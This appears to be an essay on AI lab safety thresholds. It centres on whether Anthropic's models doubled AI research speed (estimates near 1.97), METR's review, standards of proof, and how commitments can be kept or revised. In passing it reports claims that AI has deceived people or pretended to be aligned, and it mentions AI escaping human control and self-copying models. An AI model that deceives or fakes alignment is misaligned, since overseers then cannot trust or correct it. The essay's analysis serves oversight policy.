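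In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR reviewed the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

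Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time METR published. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also estimated how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labor to double the pace of overall progress. Computing power was not growing faster, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if experiments and labor matter equally, labor must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she put the increase at around tenfold, with a great deal of uncertainty. If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the threshold measures something alarming therefore depends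 partly on how fast people expect takeoff to be, which is a long-standing disagreement.

In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". Anthropic had good reason to include expectations, because it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward, according to an admission Zinner quotes. But a trigger that depends on a forecast brings back the probabilities it was supposed to replace, because people who disagree about the pace of AI next year will also disagree about whether the trigger has already occurred.

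A trigger based only on observations still requires a decision about how much evidence is enough. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a typical error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is at least two is about 46 percent. The company should act if its rule is to do so unless it can rule out a crossing, the rule it followed with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but should wait if its rule is to act only when a crossing is more likely than not. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company has met this threshold if it "determines" that it has, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to act.

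The right standard of proof is another switching probability. If unnecessary safeguards cost *c* and needed ones prevent a net harm of *h*, a company should apply the safeguards when the probability of a crossing is higher than *c*/(*c* + *h*). The cutoff is 10 percent if the harm is nine times the cost, and 50 percent if the two are equal. People who disagree about how bad an AI accident would be will therefore want different standards of proof, even if they accept the same test results.

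With a graduated response, less would depend on a single number. A company whose AI has made progress 1.97 times as fast is in nearly the same situation as one at 2.03, but only the second has crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or easier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible. The response could also grow stronger as the measurement rises, like the carbon tax tied to temperature. Companies would then gain less from small manipulations of the measurement, but people would have to agree on more numbers in advance.

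A company that changes a threshold may have learned something, may want to avoid honoring it, or both. Anthropic relaxed its rule about models that copy themselves, explaining that the ability had seemed more dangerous before anyone understood it well. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, instead proposes honoring the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI deceived people or pretended to be aligned. It argues that AI has already met or nearly met those conditions, so companies should pause. But people in 2020 might have chosen the wrong triggers, and we cannot know exactly what they would have written.

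In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like companies to honor their thresholds anyway. This would sometimes mean pausing for a harmless model, but it would show others that the company keeps its promises even when they are inconvenient. A company could also agree that any change to a threshold will take effect only after the company's next model, so it cannot adjust the rule to suit a result it has already seen.

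Unclear thresholds also make it harder for several parties to act together. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to give too little, so each sees less point in giving. Rival AI companies that disagree about where the danger begins could fail in the same way, with each waiting for clearer evidence that the others will stop.

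*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would let government AI safety institutes decide when AI is too close to escaping human control. This postpones the crucial detail, as one reader objected, but countries may find it easier to agree on who should judge than on a numerical threshold that will need revising as AI changes. The judges would also need more freedom to publish evidence than METR had. Anthropic let METR see extensive private data, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help other AI developers move faster. A foreign government asked to halt its own companies because of such a report would have to trust the verdict without seeing most of that evidence.
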